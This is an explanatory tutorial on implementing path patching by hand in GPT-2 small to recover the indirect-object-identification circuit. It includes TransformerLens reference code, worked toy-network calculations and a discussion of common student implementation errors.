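# Implementing path patching by hand in GPT-2 small, and the errors students make

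## What path patching measures and how it is taught

Path patching is an experimental technique for finding out how the parts of a neural network affect one another. A researcher runs a language model on one prompt, replaces the output of one part with its output on a different prompt, and lets the replacement reach only one chosen destination. The change in the model's answer measures how much that route matters. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out from a model's internals which algorithm the model has learned. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced path patching to explain how GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, picks the right name to end a sentence.

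Students usually learn path patching by implementing it themselves and trying to recover the components that Wang and colleagues found. This is a good exercise because the answer is known, but mistakes are easy to miss because a wrong implementation will generally still run and produce a plausible picture.

### GPT-2 small in outline

A language model takes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and scores every token in its vocabulary on how well it would fit next. This score is called a logit. GPT-2 small is a transformer with 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads followed by an MLP, a small feed-forward network. Researchers write "9.6" for head 6 of layer 9, counting both from zero, so layer 9 is the tenth layer.

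At every token position the model keeps a vector called the residual stream. It begins as the sum of a token embedding and a position embedding, and each component then adds its own output to it. If x_i is the stream entering layer i, h_i,j the output of head j in that layer and m_i the output of the MLP, then

x_(i+1) = x_i + (h_i,0 + h_i,1 + … + h_i,11) + m_i

Each component adds its output to the residual stream without overwriting what is already there. The final stream is the sum of the embedding, 144 head outputs and 12 MLP outputs, and the logits come from that sum. Path patching relies on each head's output remaining a separate term in the sum. This lets a head in layer 2 feed a head in layer 9 directly, without going through the layers in between. It also lets an experimenter replace that term in the input to one later component while leaving it unchanged for the others.

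Attention heads are the only components that move information between positions. A head computes a query, a key and a value from the residual stream at each position. It compares the current position's query with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and turns the comparisons into weights that add up to one. Then it averages the values with those weights and writes the result into the stream at the current position. Roughly, the query encodes what kind of position to attend to, the key encodes what a position can be matched on, and the value encodes the information the head copies from it. An earlier head can therefore influence a later one in three ways. It can change the later head's queries or keys, which determine where that head attends, or its values, which determine what it copies. The query comes from the position the head writes to, while the keys and values that matter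 usually come from other positions.

MLPs work on each position separately and read the stream after the heads of the same layer have written to it. GPT-2 applies LayerNorm before each attention layer or MLP reads the stream, and once more before the logits. LayerNorm subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. It changes only the copy that the component reads, not the stream itself. The appendix of Wang and colleagues differs from the real network in two ways. Its formulas place LayerNorm after the head instead of before it, and its pseudo-code feeds each MLP only the output of the heads in its layer, although their text correctly gives the MLP the whole normalised stream.

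### The name task and its circuit

The task is to supply the last word of a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, because John is the one giving. Wang and colleagues call this task indirect object identification, or IOI. They generated prompts from 15 templates, with the two names in both orders, and used only single-token names, places and objects so that positions line up between prompts from the same template.

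Five positions come up often. IO is the token "Mary". S1 and S2 are the first and second "John", where S stands for subject. S1+1 is the token right after S1, "went". END is the last token, "to", where the model predicts the next token.

The usual measure of success is the logit difference, the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated one. Over 100,000 prompts, Wang and colleagues found a mean of 3.56, with the model scoring the correct name higher 99.3% of the time. A difference in logits is the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities, so on a prompt with a difference of 3.56, "Mary" is about 35 times as likely as "John". The logit difference doesn't include any other token. The mean probability of the correct name was only 49%, so much of the remaining probability went to tokens other than the two names.

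Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to a circuit, a subset of the model's components that is mostly responsible for it. The circuit has 26 attention heads in seven classes.

| Class | Heads | Active at | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2.2, 4.11 | S1+1 | Copy information about the subject to the next token |
| Duplicate Token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | S2 | Attend to S1 and signal that the name has occurred before |
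| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | S2 | Give a similar signal by attending to S1+1 |
| S-Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | END | Steer the Name Movers away from the repeated name |
| Name Mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | END | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Negative Name Mover | 10.7, 11.10 | END | Attend to names and push their logits down |
| Backup Name Mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | END | Take over when the Name Movers are knocked out |

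Heads in the same class can behave differently. Wang and colleagues describe heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9 as "fuzzy" members of their classes because their attention is spread over several tokens. They selected the eight backup heads by a threshold on effect size, and these heads also vary in behavior.

### From node patching to path patching

The older and simpler experiment is activation patching, here called node patching to keep the two apart. It needs a second prompt with the same structure and different names, such as "When Anna and Peter went to the store, Tom gave a drink to". The pass on the prompt under study is the original run, and the pass on the altered prompt is the counterfactual run. To test one head:

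1. Run the model on the counterfactual prompt and store the head's output.
2. Run it on the original prompt and record the logit difference.
3. Run it on the original prompt again, put the stored output in place of the head's own, let the model recompute everything that comes after, and record the logit difference again.

If the score falls, the head carried something the model needed, but the experiment doesn't show how the head affected the score. The replaced output goes into the running sum, so it affects the logits directly and also affects every later component at that position. *How To Do Patching Fast* gives the example of a tiny one-layer transformer, where patching the attention output as a node affects everything downstream, whereas patching only the connection from attention to the MLP leaves the direct connection from attention to the output unchanged.

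The S-Inhibition Heads show why this matters. Wang and colleagues took the outputs of all four heads from prompts in which the two names had traded roles, put them into the original run, and let the rest of the model recompute. The mean logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16. This change includes the heads' effects through later layers, and they write little of the answer to the logits directly. When Wang and colleagues patched single heads along the direct route to the logits, only the three Name Movers and the two Negative Name Movers stood out, all in the last three layers. The S-Inhibition Heads act mainly through the queries of the Name Movers, changing where those heads attend.

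In a recorded class on circuits from Bau Lab (2026), an interpretability group at Northeastern University, David Bau asked students to imagine a time traveller who prevents the Second World War by moving a cup of coffee across a café table. The traveller learns that the cup was important, but nothing about the chain of missed meetings that connected it to the war. Similarly, node patching shows that a component matters, but not the path by which it affects the output.

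Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to address this problem. They choose a sender, the head whose output they replace, and a receiver, which is either the queries, keys or values of later heads or the final residual stream. The method takes four forward passes. In one of them, they hold every other head at its value from the original run, so the change can reach the receiver only through the residual stream and the MLPs. They therefore count a path as direct if it passes through no other attention head, even if it passes through three MLPs. This surprises people who think of an edge in a graph as a single wire.

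A student in the Bau Lab class asked why the direct effect matters, when a head's whole job might be to pass information to another head. Wang and colleagues found such heads by working backwards from the output. They first looked for heads with a direct effect on the logits and found the Name Movers. They then made the Name Movers' queries the receiver and found the S-Inhibition Heads. Next they made the S-Inhibition Heads' values the receiver, and they continued this way towards the input. A head that works through another head turns up one step later, when the component it directly feeds is the receiver. Node patching alone would identify all these heads together, and the researcher would have to guess how they were connected.

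### The ARENA exercises

Much of the hands-on teaching follows notebook 1.4.1 in the curriculum of ARENA (the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator), a training programme for people who want to do technical AI safety work. *The IOI circuit & activation patching*, an unsigned study guide to the course from arena-in-12-weeks, gives the order of the parts. Students first set up the model and the task, then do logit attribution, which measures how far each component's output already points towards the correct name. Next they do activation patching, then path patching, and then replicate the full circuit. A bonus section covers oddities such as the negative and backup heads.

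Callum McDougall built these exercises, starting from the *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a notebook by Neel Nanda that goes through part of the same analysis. The notebook uses TransformerLens, a software library for reading and changing a model's activations. McDougall replicated the rest of the analysis from the paper, and most of the coding went into path patching. Path patching has many variants, some quite complicated, and McDougall had to combine them into one function that could reproduce the paper's results on the circuit. Because of that experience, the exercises start with the simplest variant, from a component to the final value of the residual stream, and move on to harder receivers later. Mistakes that McDougall got stuck on and then worked out during the replication were likely to become hints.

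McDougall also likes a section to end with a satisfying result, ideally a plot, and not just a passed test. This is surely good for morale, but it is a weaker check on the code than it looks. According to arena-in-12-weeks, patching heads one by one in part three should make 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 stand out as strongly positive and 10.7 and 11.10 as strongly negative. Wang and colleagues found the same five heads with path patching to the logits. A student who forgets to hold the other heads fixed in part four, and so does node patching by accident, will probably see these five heads again and may well conclude that the code works.

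The direction of patching also changes between part three and part four, which is easy to miss. In arena-in-12-weeks' *Finding circuits in language models*, which seems to be a newer version of the same guide, the activation-patching experiment copies values from the normal prompt into a run on the altered one and measures how much of the correct answer comes back. When Wang and colleagues path patch, they instead copy values from the altered prompt into the normal run and measure how much the score falls.

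The guide also alters the prompt differently from Wang and colleagues. It changes only the second mention of the subject, so that "Mary" becomes the repeated name and "John" the right answer. Wang and colleagues replace the names with three unrelated ones. A Name Mover's output from the guide's altered prompt would raise the logit for "John", while its output from Wang and colleagues' prompt would raise the logit for some third name, which the logit difference doesn't include. The guide's replacement should therefore move the score roughly twice as far, so a student can't compare scores across the two parts without checking which prompt supplied the replacement.

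Not everyone who starts the notebook reaches path patching. The newer guide tells readers to stop before it and lists it as optional.

### What is known about student errors

There appears to be no systematic study that classifies and counts the mistakes students make with path patching. The existing evidence is scattered and indirect.

The most specific remark comes from the older arena-in-12-weeks guide, which recommends strict names for the variables that hold the clean and corrupted prompts and their activations because "Most bugs are swapped variables". This is plausible to anyone who has written such code, but the guide gives no data for it. The advice also comes from a session whose core work ends with activation patching, so it may not carry over to path patching, which has more passes and more stored activations to confuse. The hints in the ARENA notebook began as the difficulties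 of one experienced programmer working from the paper, who presumably got past some obstacles that stop a beginner. Public write-ups are also biased, since they can only report the bugs that somebody noticed.

The Bau Lab recording is more useful because one can hear people failing to follow. The lecturer went through the four passes and immediately conceded that they were "very confusing". Someone asked why the heads between sender and receiver do not change when the model runs again on an altered input. The lecturer replied that they would change, but the experimenter prevents it by putting their old values back. The questioner was still unsure how to guarantee that they stay the same. The MLPs were also confusing. The lecturer first told the class to imagine them fixed, then explained that Wang and colleagues recompute them, and then wondered aloud why certain arrows in the paper's diagram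 were red. The discussion involved no code, but these people would have carried the same uncertainty about what stays fixed into an implementation.

Some of the confusion may come from the teaching material. Northeastern University's *Week 8*, a course page on circuits, tells students to run the model up to the receiver, replace the sender's output, let the receiver read the modified stream, and continue the forward pass normally. The instructions don't specify how to treat the heads in between. A student could take them to mean that only the sender's term in the receiver's input changes, which would leave those heads at their old values. A student could also replace the output where the sender writes it and let every later layer recompute, which is node patching.

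## From one head to the output: the basic exercise

The Northeastern instructions don't specify what happens to the heads between the sender and the receiver. Wang and colleagues specify this in Appendix B of their paper, which gives the procedure step by step. The procedure is easiest to follow with one head as the sender and the final residual stream as the receiver. Only one LayerNorm and the unembedding, the matrix that turns the stream into logits, come after that stream. Students repeat the experiment for each of the 144 heads and get a 12-by-12 grid of scores. Each score measures how much one head's output affects the answer when the change can't affect any other head's output.

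### The pairs of prompts

Wang and colleagues pair each original prompt with a copy that uses three unrelated random names, like the earlier example with Anna, Peter and Tom. The grammar stays the same, but the copy has no repeated name to detect and no single right answer.

A student might instead use another ordinary IOI prompt with new names, such as "When Anna and Peter went to the store, Peter gave a drink to". The names change, but the second name is still the one repeated, and the repeat is in the same place. Some heads' effects depend mostly on that repetition and its position. When Wang and colleagues patched the Induction and Duplicate Token Heads from prompts with a different subject in the same position, the logit difference moved by less than 8% of the drop from patching the S-Inhibition Heads. When they altered the position signal instead, it moved by at least 88% of that drop.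 A correct implementation can therefore make important heads look unimportant if the partner prompt is the wrong kind.

When Wang and colleagues knock out a head, they also use three-name prompts, but they replace the head's output with its average over many prompts from the same template. Path patching instead uses the sender's output on the one partner prompt.

They average the result over more than 200 pairs. Individual prompts differ a lot. In the TransformerLens demo notebook, eight IOI prompts have logit differences between 1.72 and 5.77 before any patching. *attribution_path_patch.py*, a script built on the ARENA exercise, sets up only 25 pairs. That is enough to check that the code runs, and probably enough to see the strongest heads, but I would not trust it to rank the weak ones.

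According to TransformerLens, the bias in GPT-2's final LayerNorm raises the logit for "John" by 1 relative to "Mary". A path-patching score subtracts two logit differences on the same prompt, so a constant preference like this for a common name cancels without averaging.

### The four passes

For one sender and one pair of prompts, the method goes as follows.

- **Pass A:** Run the model on the counterfactual prompt and store the output of every head.
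- **Pass B:** Run it on the original prompt, store the output of every head, and record the logit difference.
- **Pass C:** Run it on the original prompt again. Give the sender its output from pass A and every other head its output from pass B. Let the MLPs and LayerNorms compute from whatever now reaches them. Save the value of the receiver, which here is the final residual stream.
- **Pass D:** Run it on the original prompt once more, changing nothing except the receiver, which takes the value saved in pass C. Record the logit difference.

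The score is the logit difference in pass D minus the one in pass B.

Most of the freezing in pass C has no effect. Heads in earlier layers, and the other 11 heads in the sender's layer, read the stream before the sender writes to it, so they would produce their old values anyway. Without freezing, only heads in later layers would change. Overwriting all the heads is still simplest to code, and it does no harm.

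The MLPs do change. The MLP in the sender's own layer runs after the heads, so it reads the replaced output immediately. Its own output then changes, and so does the input to the next MLP. For a sender in layer l,

saved stream = original final stream + (h_cf − h_orig) + Δm_l + Δm_(l+1) + … + Δm_11

Here h_orig and h_cf are the sender's outputs in the original and counterfactual runs, and Δm_i is the change in the output of MLP i between pass B and pass C. The other heads add nothing to the right-hand side because their outputs are the same in both passes.

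A direct route can therefore go through any selection of the MLPs from layer l upwards. A head in layer 11 has two routes to the output, one straight and one through the last MLP. A head in layer 9 has eight, and a head in layer 0 has 4,096. In *IPE*, Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025) criticise path patching because it replaces a set of paths that share certain edges, so it cannot trace a single one. They propose a method that isolates one complete path from input to output. The criticism is fair, but it matters less for someone who only wants to know whether a head needs other heads to affect the answer, because that test requires patching all the direct routes together.

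Appendix B describes pass C in two ways, which can confuse a student who compares them. The text describes a full forward pass in which the experimenter overwrites the heads. The pseudo-code, Algorithm 1, starts from a copy of the original activations, inserts the sender's counterfactual output, and recomputes only the MLPs between sender and receiver. It omits the LayerNorm recomputation described in the text. With that step added, the two procedures give the same numbers. The full pass is easier to write with hooks, but Algorithm 1 does less computation.

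### A toy network

A network small enough to calculate by hand makes the passes easier to follow. It has a sender a, an MLP m, a later head b and an output Y:

m = 0.5a

b = 2(a + m)

Y = a + m + b

The MLP reads the sender, the later head reads both, and the output is the sum of all three, as in a residual stream. Y plays the part of the final stream and of the logit difference at once. Let a be 2 in the original run and 0 in the counterfactual run. Hand calculation gives these values:

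| Pass | a | m | b | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: counterfactual run | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: original run | 2 | 1 | 6 | 2 + 1 + 6 = 9 |
| C: a patched, b frozen, m recomputed | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 + 0 + 6 = 6 |
| D: original run with Y patched | 2 | 1 | 6 | 6 (from pass C) |

The direct effect of a on Y is 6 − 9 = −3. Two units of the drop come from the sender's term in the sum, and one comes from the MLP, whose output falls from 1 to 0 when its input falls. The later head's output would also have fallen if it had not been held fixed, but that effect is indirect because it goes through another head.

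The toy network has no LayerNorm, token positions or nonlinearity, so it can only test whether the right components change. A student can still check their own patching procedure by writing the three equations in Python, running the procedure on them, and seeing whether it returns −3.

### Why pass D is so short here

In the last row of the table, the network computes a, m and b exactly as in pass B and then discards the result. GPT-2 does the same when the receiver is the final residual stream. The model runs its 12 layers on the original prompt and produces the same final stream as before, and the experimenter then replaces all of it with the stream from pass C.

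The student only needs to run the last step of the forward pass, applying the final LayerNorm and the unembedding to the saved residual stream. In TransformerLens, this step is `logits = Unembed(LayerNorm(final_residual_stream))`. The LayerNorm should compute its scale from the patched stream, and this choice affects the result.

Pass C already produces these logits if it runs to the end, because nothing changes the final stream after the hook saves it, so in this exercise a student can read the result from pass C. This shortcut fails when the receiver is another head's queries, keys or values. Pass C then freezes the receiving head's output, so the change can't pass through that head, and the student needs to run a real pass D to see the effect on the logits. A student who learned the shortcut without learning why it works could easily use it in that case too.

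### Where the hooks attach

A head averages its values into a short vector, multiplies this vector by an output matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream. The convenient place to patch is just before the multiplication, where the vectors for the 12 heads are still separate. The output matrix is the same in both runs, so replacing the short vector replaces the head's whole contribution to the stream.

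TransformerLens calls this activation `hook_z`. The library changed its naming in April 2026, when *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) announced TransformerBridge, a new way of loading models. Older tutorials load GPT-2 through the HookedTransformer class, which still works in version 3, but the maintainers intend to remove it in the next major version. According to TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* and *transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components.attention module*, the names that matter for this exercise correspond as follows, where N is the number of prompts and T is the number of tokens in each.

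| Activation | Older name | Version 3 name | Shape | In pass C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head outputs before the output matrix | `blocks.{i}.attn.hook_z` | `blocks.{i}.attn.o.hook_in` | [N, T, 12, d_head] | Overwrite |
| MLP output | `blocks.{i}.hook_mlp_out` | `blocks.{i}.mlp.hook_out` | [N, T, d_model] | Leave alone |
| Final residual stream | `blocks.11.hook_resid_post` | `blocks.11.hook_out` | [N, T, d_model] | Save |

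The TransformerLens documentation is inconsistent about when the older names work. According to *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode*, the older names and the separate dimension for heads require a call to `enable_compatibility_mode()`, but the migration guide shows an older name working on any bridge. The safe course is to make the call and then print the shape of `hook_z`.

The shape matters because `z[:, :, 6]` selects head 6 only if the tensor has a separate dimension for heads. If the shape is [N, T, d_model], the same code selects the seventh number in a long vector without raising an error. Writing `z[:, :, 6, :]` would raise an error immediately, because the tensor has too few dimensions. According to a comment in the library's source code, reproduced in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/ActivationCache.py*, keeping track of indexes and dimensions is the biggest source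 of bugs when working with stored activations.

By default the compatibility call also rewrites the model's weights, for example by folding LayerNorm's learned scale into the next matrix. This shouldn't affect path-patching scores, because the folding leaves the model's function unchanged. The call also centres the unembedding, but this shifts every logit by the same amount, which cancels in the logit difference. The student still has to make the call before storing any activations, because it moves the value biases out of the head outputs and into the layer's output bias. Patching in head outputs stored earlier would add those biases a second time. TransformerLens also warns against making the call twice, which is easy to do by rerunning a notebook cell.

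### Reference code

The following pseudocode is close to working Python. It assumes that all prompts have the same number of tokens, with END last.

```python
# orig_tokens, cf_tokens: [N, T]
model = TransformerBridge.boot_transformers("openai-community/gpt2")
model.enable_compatibility_mode()        # once, before storing anything

def z_name(i):
    return f"blocks.{i}.attn.hook_z"     # [N, T, 12, d_head]

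_, cf = model.run_with_cache(cf_tokens)                  # pass A
orig_logits, orig = model.run_with_cache(orig_tokens)    # pass B
baseline = logit_diff(orig_logits)       # logits: [N, T, d_vocab]

for layer in range(12):
    for head in range(12):

        def make_hook(i):
            new_z = orig[z_name(i)].clone()      # freeze layer i's heads
            if i == layer:                       # patch the sender
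                new_z[:, :, head, :] = cf[z_name(i)][:, :, head, :]
            return lambda z, hook: new_z

        saved = {}
        def save(resid, hook):                   # [N, T, d_model]
            saved["final"] = resid.clone()       # read only, no change

        hooks = [(z_name(i), make_hook(i)) for i in range(12)]
        hooks.append(("blocks.11.hook_out", save))
        model.run_with_hooks(orig_tokens, fwd_hooks=hooks)      # pass C

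        # pass D, reduced to its last step
        logits = model.unembed(model.ln_final(saved["final"]))
        score[layer, head] = logit_diff(logits) - baseline
```

The function `logit_diff` takes the logits at END, subtracts the repeated name's logit from the correct name's, and averages over the N prompts. The names need their leading space, since " Mary" and "Mary" are different tokens.

TransformerLens' *The Hook System* explains that a hook that returns a tensor replaces the activation, and one that returns nothing leaves it unchanged. So the function that `make_hook` produces returns a value, and `save` doesn't. No hook modifies an MLP or a LayerNorm, so these recompute without extra code.

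The code patches the sender at every position, but Wang and colleagues patch it only at END. Both methods give the same score for this receiver because a change at "store" or "John" cannot reach END. Only attention moves information between positions, and every head other than the sender is frozen.

### The cost of a full sweep

Brunello and colleagues describe the method as taking four forward passes per edge. Repeating them for each of the 144 heads would take 576 passes. But passes A and B don't depend on the sender, so the student can run them once and reuse the stored activations, which brings the total to 2 + 144 + 144 = 290. If the student runs only the last step of pass D, the sweep takes 146 passes over the batch of prompts.

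Algorithm 1 needs even less computation. The hooked version of pass C computes all 12 attention layers and then discards the results, so the full sweep computes 1,728 attention layers and as many MLPs. Recomputing only the MLPs from the sender's layer upwards takes 936 MLP evaluations and no attention. For a model as small as GPT-2 small, the saving is hardly worth the extra code, and the hooked version has the advantage of following the written description line by line.

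### The published result

In the sweep by Wang and colleagues, patching any of the three Name Movers (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) caused a large drop in the logit difference, while patching either of the two Negative Name Movers (10.7 and 11.10) caused a large increase.

The patch removes the head's normal contribution, so the score has the opposite sign to that contribution. A drop means the head's output favoured "Mary" over "John", while an increase means it favoured "John" and the model does better on this measure without it. Wang and colleagues speculate that the two heads that show an increase help the model hedge, which reduces its training loss when it is wrong.

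The ARENA activation-patching exercise patches in the other direction, so the same five heads get the opposite signs. If the colours flip between the two exercises, the student has not necessarily made a mistake. Scales also vary. Wang and colleagues express changes as percentages of the original logit difference, so the toy network's score of −3 would be −33%.

You can't tell from a large score how a head produces its effect. The logit difference falls if the logit for "Mary" drops or the logit for "John" rises. Wang and colleagues therefore ran other tests after the sweep. They found that heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 put an average of 0.59 of their attention on the IO token, and that the more a head attended to a name, the more its output pointed towards that name's logit. They also took the residual stream at a name token, passed it through the head's value and output matrices as if the head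 attended only to that token, and checked whether the name was among the top five logits. It was in more than 95% of samples for each of the three heads, against less than 20% for an average head. For 10.7 and 11.10 they ran the test with the sign of the output reversed and got 98%, against 12% for an average head. These tests are better evidence than the patching scores that the heads copy names.

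Small scores also need care, because they measure a head's contribution only in the intact model. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three Name Movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, although they had expected the behaviour to collapse. They then repeated the head-to-output sweep on the damaged model. Heads with very small scores in the first sweep were now the main contributors, and head 10.7 had switched from lowering the logit difference to raising it.

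## From one head to another head's queries, keys or values

The sweep to the final residual stream finds the Name Movers, but it doesn't show why they attend to "Mary" and not to "John". Some earlier head must give them that information. To find it, students repeat the experiment with the queries of heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 as the receiver, again using each of the 144 heads in turn as the sender. The score is still a change in the logit difference, but it now measures how much the sender affects the answer through those three heads' queries.

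Passes A and B stay the same. Pass C needs a new hook to save the queries, and pass D now has to be a real forward pass.

### Why the queries

A sender could also affect the Name Movers through their keys or values. Wang and colleagues ruled these out by argument, without testing them. The Name Movers' values seem to just copy the token they attend to, and "Mary" comes so early in the sentence that its key probably contains little about the task.

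Each position in GPT-2 attends only to itself and earlier positions, so the key at "Mary" depends only on "When Mary". Neither that key nor the key at the first "John" can encode the fact that "John" will occur twice. The query at END can encode it because it can depend on every token in the prompt.

Teaching materials disagree on this point. The circuits page from Northeastern University uses the Name Movers as its example of earlier heads changing a later head's keys. In *Circuit Discovery*, notes for another course, Yao and Prakash (2024) correctly describe the S-Inhibition Heads as affecting the Name Movers' queries. If a student follows the Northeastern page, patches head 8.6 at END and makes the Name Movers' keys at "Mary" the receiver, the score will be zero even if the code is perfect, because a change at END can't reach an earlier position.

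### Saving a query from a frozen head

Pass C freezes the output of every head except the sender, including the three receiving heads. Students often find it odd that a frozen head can still supply a new query. This is possible because the head computes its query before the output that is frozen.

When pass C reaches layer 9, the residual stream contains the sender's counterfactual output and whatever the MLPs have computed from it. Head 9.6 computes new queries from this stream, and a hook saves them. The head then computes a new output, but the freezing hook replaces it with the output from the original run. In pass D, the student runs the original prompt again, inserts the saved queries, and freezes nothing.

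The code below continues from the code for the first exercise and uses the same stored activations.

```python
receivers = {9: [6, 9], 10: [0]}         # layer: heads

def q_name(i):
    return f"blocks.{i}.attn.hook_q"     # [N, T, 12, d_head]

for layer in range(12):
    for head in range(12):

        def freeze(i):
            new_z = orig[z_name(i)].clone()
            if i == layer:               # patch the sender, at END only
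                new_z[:, -1, head, :] = cf[z_name(i)][:, -1, head, :]
            return lambda z, hook: new_z

        saved_q = {}
        def save(i):
            def read(q, hook):           # returns nothing, so q is unchanged
                saved_q[i] = q.clone()
            return read

        hooks = [(z_name(i), freeze(i)) for i in range(12)]
        hooks += [(q_name(i), save(i)) for i in receivers]
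        model.run_with_hooks(orig_tokens, fwd_hooks=hooks)        # pass C

        def insert(i):
            def write(q, hook):
                q = q.clone()
                for h in receivers[i]:
                    q[:, -1, h, :] = saved_q[i][:, -1, h, :]
                return q
            return write

        hooks = [(q_name(i), insert(i)) for i in receivers]
        logits = model.run_with_hooks(orig_tokens, fwd_hooks=hooks)  # pass D
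        score[layer, head] = logit_diff(logits) - baseline
```

The sender and the queries change only at END, where the Name Movers write their output. The sweep now takes the full 290 forward passes.

The shape of `hook_q` is worth printing before running the sweep. TransformerLens documents this activation under its newer name, `blocks.{i}.attn.q.hook_out`, and gives two shapes for it on the same page, one with a separate dimension for heads and one without.

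### The toy network with b as receiver

In the toy network, the later head b reads a + m and doubles it. Making b the receiver means saving that input in pass C and inserting it in pass D. Hand calculation gives:

| Pass | a | m | Input to b | b | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B: original run | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| C: a patched, b's output frozen | 0 | 0 | 0 (saved) | 6 | 6 |
| D: original run with b's input patched | 2 | 1 | 0 (inserted) | 0 | 2 + 1 + 0 = 3 |

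The effect of a on the output through b is 3 − 9 = −6. In pass D, the sender and the MLP have their original values again, so the replacement changes only b's contribution to Y.

In the row for pass C, b's input of 0 and output of 6 are mismatched on purpose. The student wants to measure the input, and the old output keeps the change from spreading through b before pass D.

### One pass C for three receivers

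The student can save the queries of heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 in a single pass C. Changes in the two layer 9 heads could otherwise affect 10.0, but their outputs are frozen, so the query saved for 10.0 is the same whether or not the student also saves theirs. Wang and colleagues illustrate their method with receivers 2.0 and 3.1, which are also in different layers. Their pseudo-code makes a separate copy of the activations for each receiver, which gives the same values as a single pass.

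A receiving head's output needs to be frozen like any other head's. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) describes a pass C that restores every downstream component except the receivers, which the model recomputes. That is correct if "receiver" means a query. If a student takes it to mean the whole head, head 9.6 produces a new output in pass C, and the query saved for head 10.0 then includes an effect that passed through 9.6.

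In pass D, the student inserts the three saved queries together. Head 10.0 keeps its inserted query even though the outputs of 9.6 and 9.9 have already changed. If the student patches only the query of 9.6, head 10.0 computes its own query from a residual stream that contains the new output of 9.6. The three receivers' separate scores therefore may not add up to the joint score, and a discrepancy isn't a sign of a bug.

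Because pass D recomputes everything after the receivers, the score also includes the responses of the Negative and Backup Name Movers. A sender can change a Name Mover's attention a lot and still get a modest score if later heads compensate.

### Senders that must score zero

A head can't affect the query of another head in its own layer or an earlier one, since those heads read the residual stream before it writes. If 9.6 is the only receiver, all 36 senders in layers 9, 10 and 11 must score zero, apart from rounding error.

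With all three Name Movers as receivers, only the 24 senders in layers 10 and 11 must score zero. A head in layer 9, including the receivers 9.6 and 9.9, can still affect the query of 10.0, so a non-zero score there is not an error. A student could save 48 passes by skipping the last two layers, but running them helps check the code.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) uses the same fact as a control in GPT-2 small. The experiment swaps the outputs of heads 9.6 and 9.9 and estimates how much other heads inherit from them. A sound estimate should be clearly nonzero for heads in layers 10 and 11 and zero for heads in layer 8 and earlier. The analysis leaves out 9.0 and 9.7, which share a layer with the swapped heads.

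### The published backward trace

At each step of their backward trace, Wang and colleagues found the following senders, all of which lowered the logit difference when patched.

| Receiver | Position of the receiver | Senders |
|---|---|---|
| Final residual stream | END | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 |
| Queries of the Name Movers | END | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 |
| Values of the S-Inhibition Heads | S2 | 0.1, 3.0, 5.5, 6.9 |
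| Keys of the S-Inhibition Heads | S2 | 0.10, 5.8, 5.9 |
| Keys of the Induction Heads | S1+1 | 2.2, 4.11 |

After finding the four S-Inhibition Heads, Wang and colleagues patched all of them into the Name Movers' queries at once and found that the Name Movers attended more to S1 and less to "Mary". The attention weights are useful evidence because they show how the answer got worse, whereas the score shows only that it did.

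The S-Inhibition Heads send two kinds of information. One is the identity of the repeated name, and the other is the position where it first occurred. To separate them, Wang and colleagues used node patching with prompts that altered one or both. Removing the name information lowered the mean logit difference from 3.55 to 2.45, while reversing the position information took it to −0.99. A simple formula fits all six combinations they tried, with a mean error of 7% of the baseline:

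logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

Here each variable is 1 for original information and −1 for reversed information, and the name variable is 0 for an unrelated name.

But the S-Inhibition Heads put an average of 0.51 of their attention on S2 and don't attend directly to S1, so other heads must have already brought the position of S1 to S2. The next receivers were therefore the S-Inhibition Heads' values at S2. Wang and colleagues tested all three inputs this time and found that the values mattered most, the keys mattered somewhat, and the queries had no significant direct effect.

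Wang and colleagues found four senders through the values. The Duplicate Token Heads 0.1 and 3.0 attend directly to the first "John", and the Induction Heads 5.5 and 6.9 attend to "went". Attending to "went" helps only if that position records that "John" came before it. Heads 2.2 and 4.11 write that record, and the Induction Heads read it through their keys. Wang and colleagues also tried the Induction Heads' queries at S2 as the receiver and found no significant effect.

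Other tests support these roles. On a sequence of random tokens repeated in the same order, heads 2.2 and 4.11 scored highest for attending to the previous token. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 were among the top three for attending to an earlier copy of the current token, and heads 5.5 and 6.9 were among the top five for attending to the token after that copy.

Wang and colleagues also isolated the circuit by knocking out every head outside it, which left a logit difference of about 3.1. Knocking out a whole class of heads within the isolated circuit reduced this to 0.24 for the S-Inhibition Heads, 0.60 for the Duplicate Token Heads, 0.97 for the Induction Heads and 1.31 for the Previous Token Heads. So the early heads matter a good deal, even though their effect reaches the output only through two or three later heads.

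### Replication and later use

Merullo and colleagues repeated the procedure in GPT-2 medium. They patched into the mover heads' queries and found three inhibition heads, then patched into those heads' values and found induction and duplicate token heads. Using different subsets of the mover heads as receivers made no noticeable difference. But when they patched into the queries of the negative mover head 19.1, they found a mostly different set of senders (16.0, 18.2 and 18.9). Grouping receivers is safe when they rely on the same inputs, which a student can only check by also running them separately.

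Brunello and colleagues also recovered the known circuit with their single-path method, which is reassuring given their criticism of path patching.

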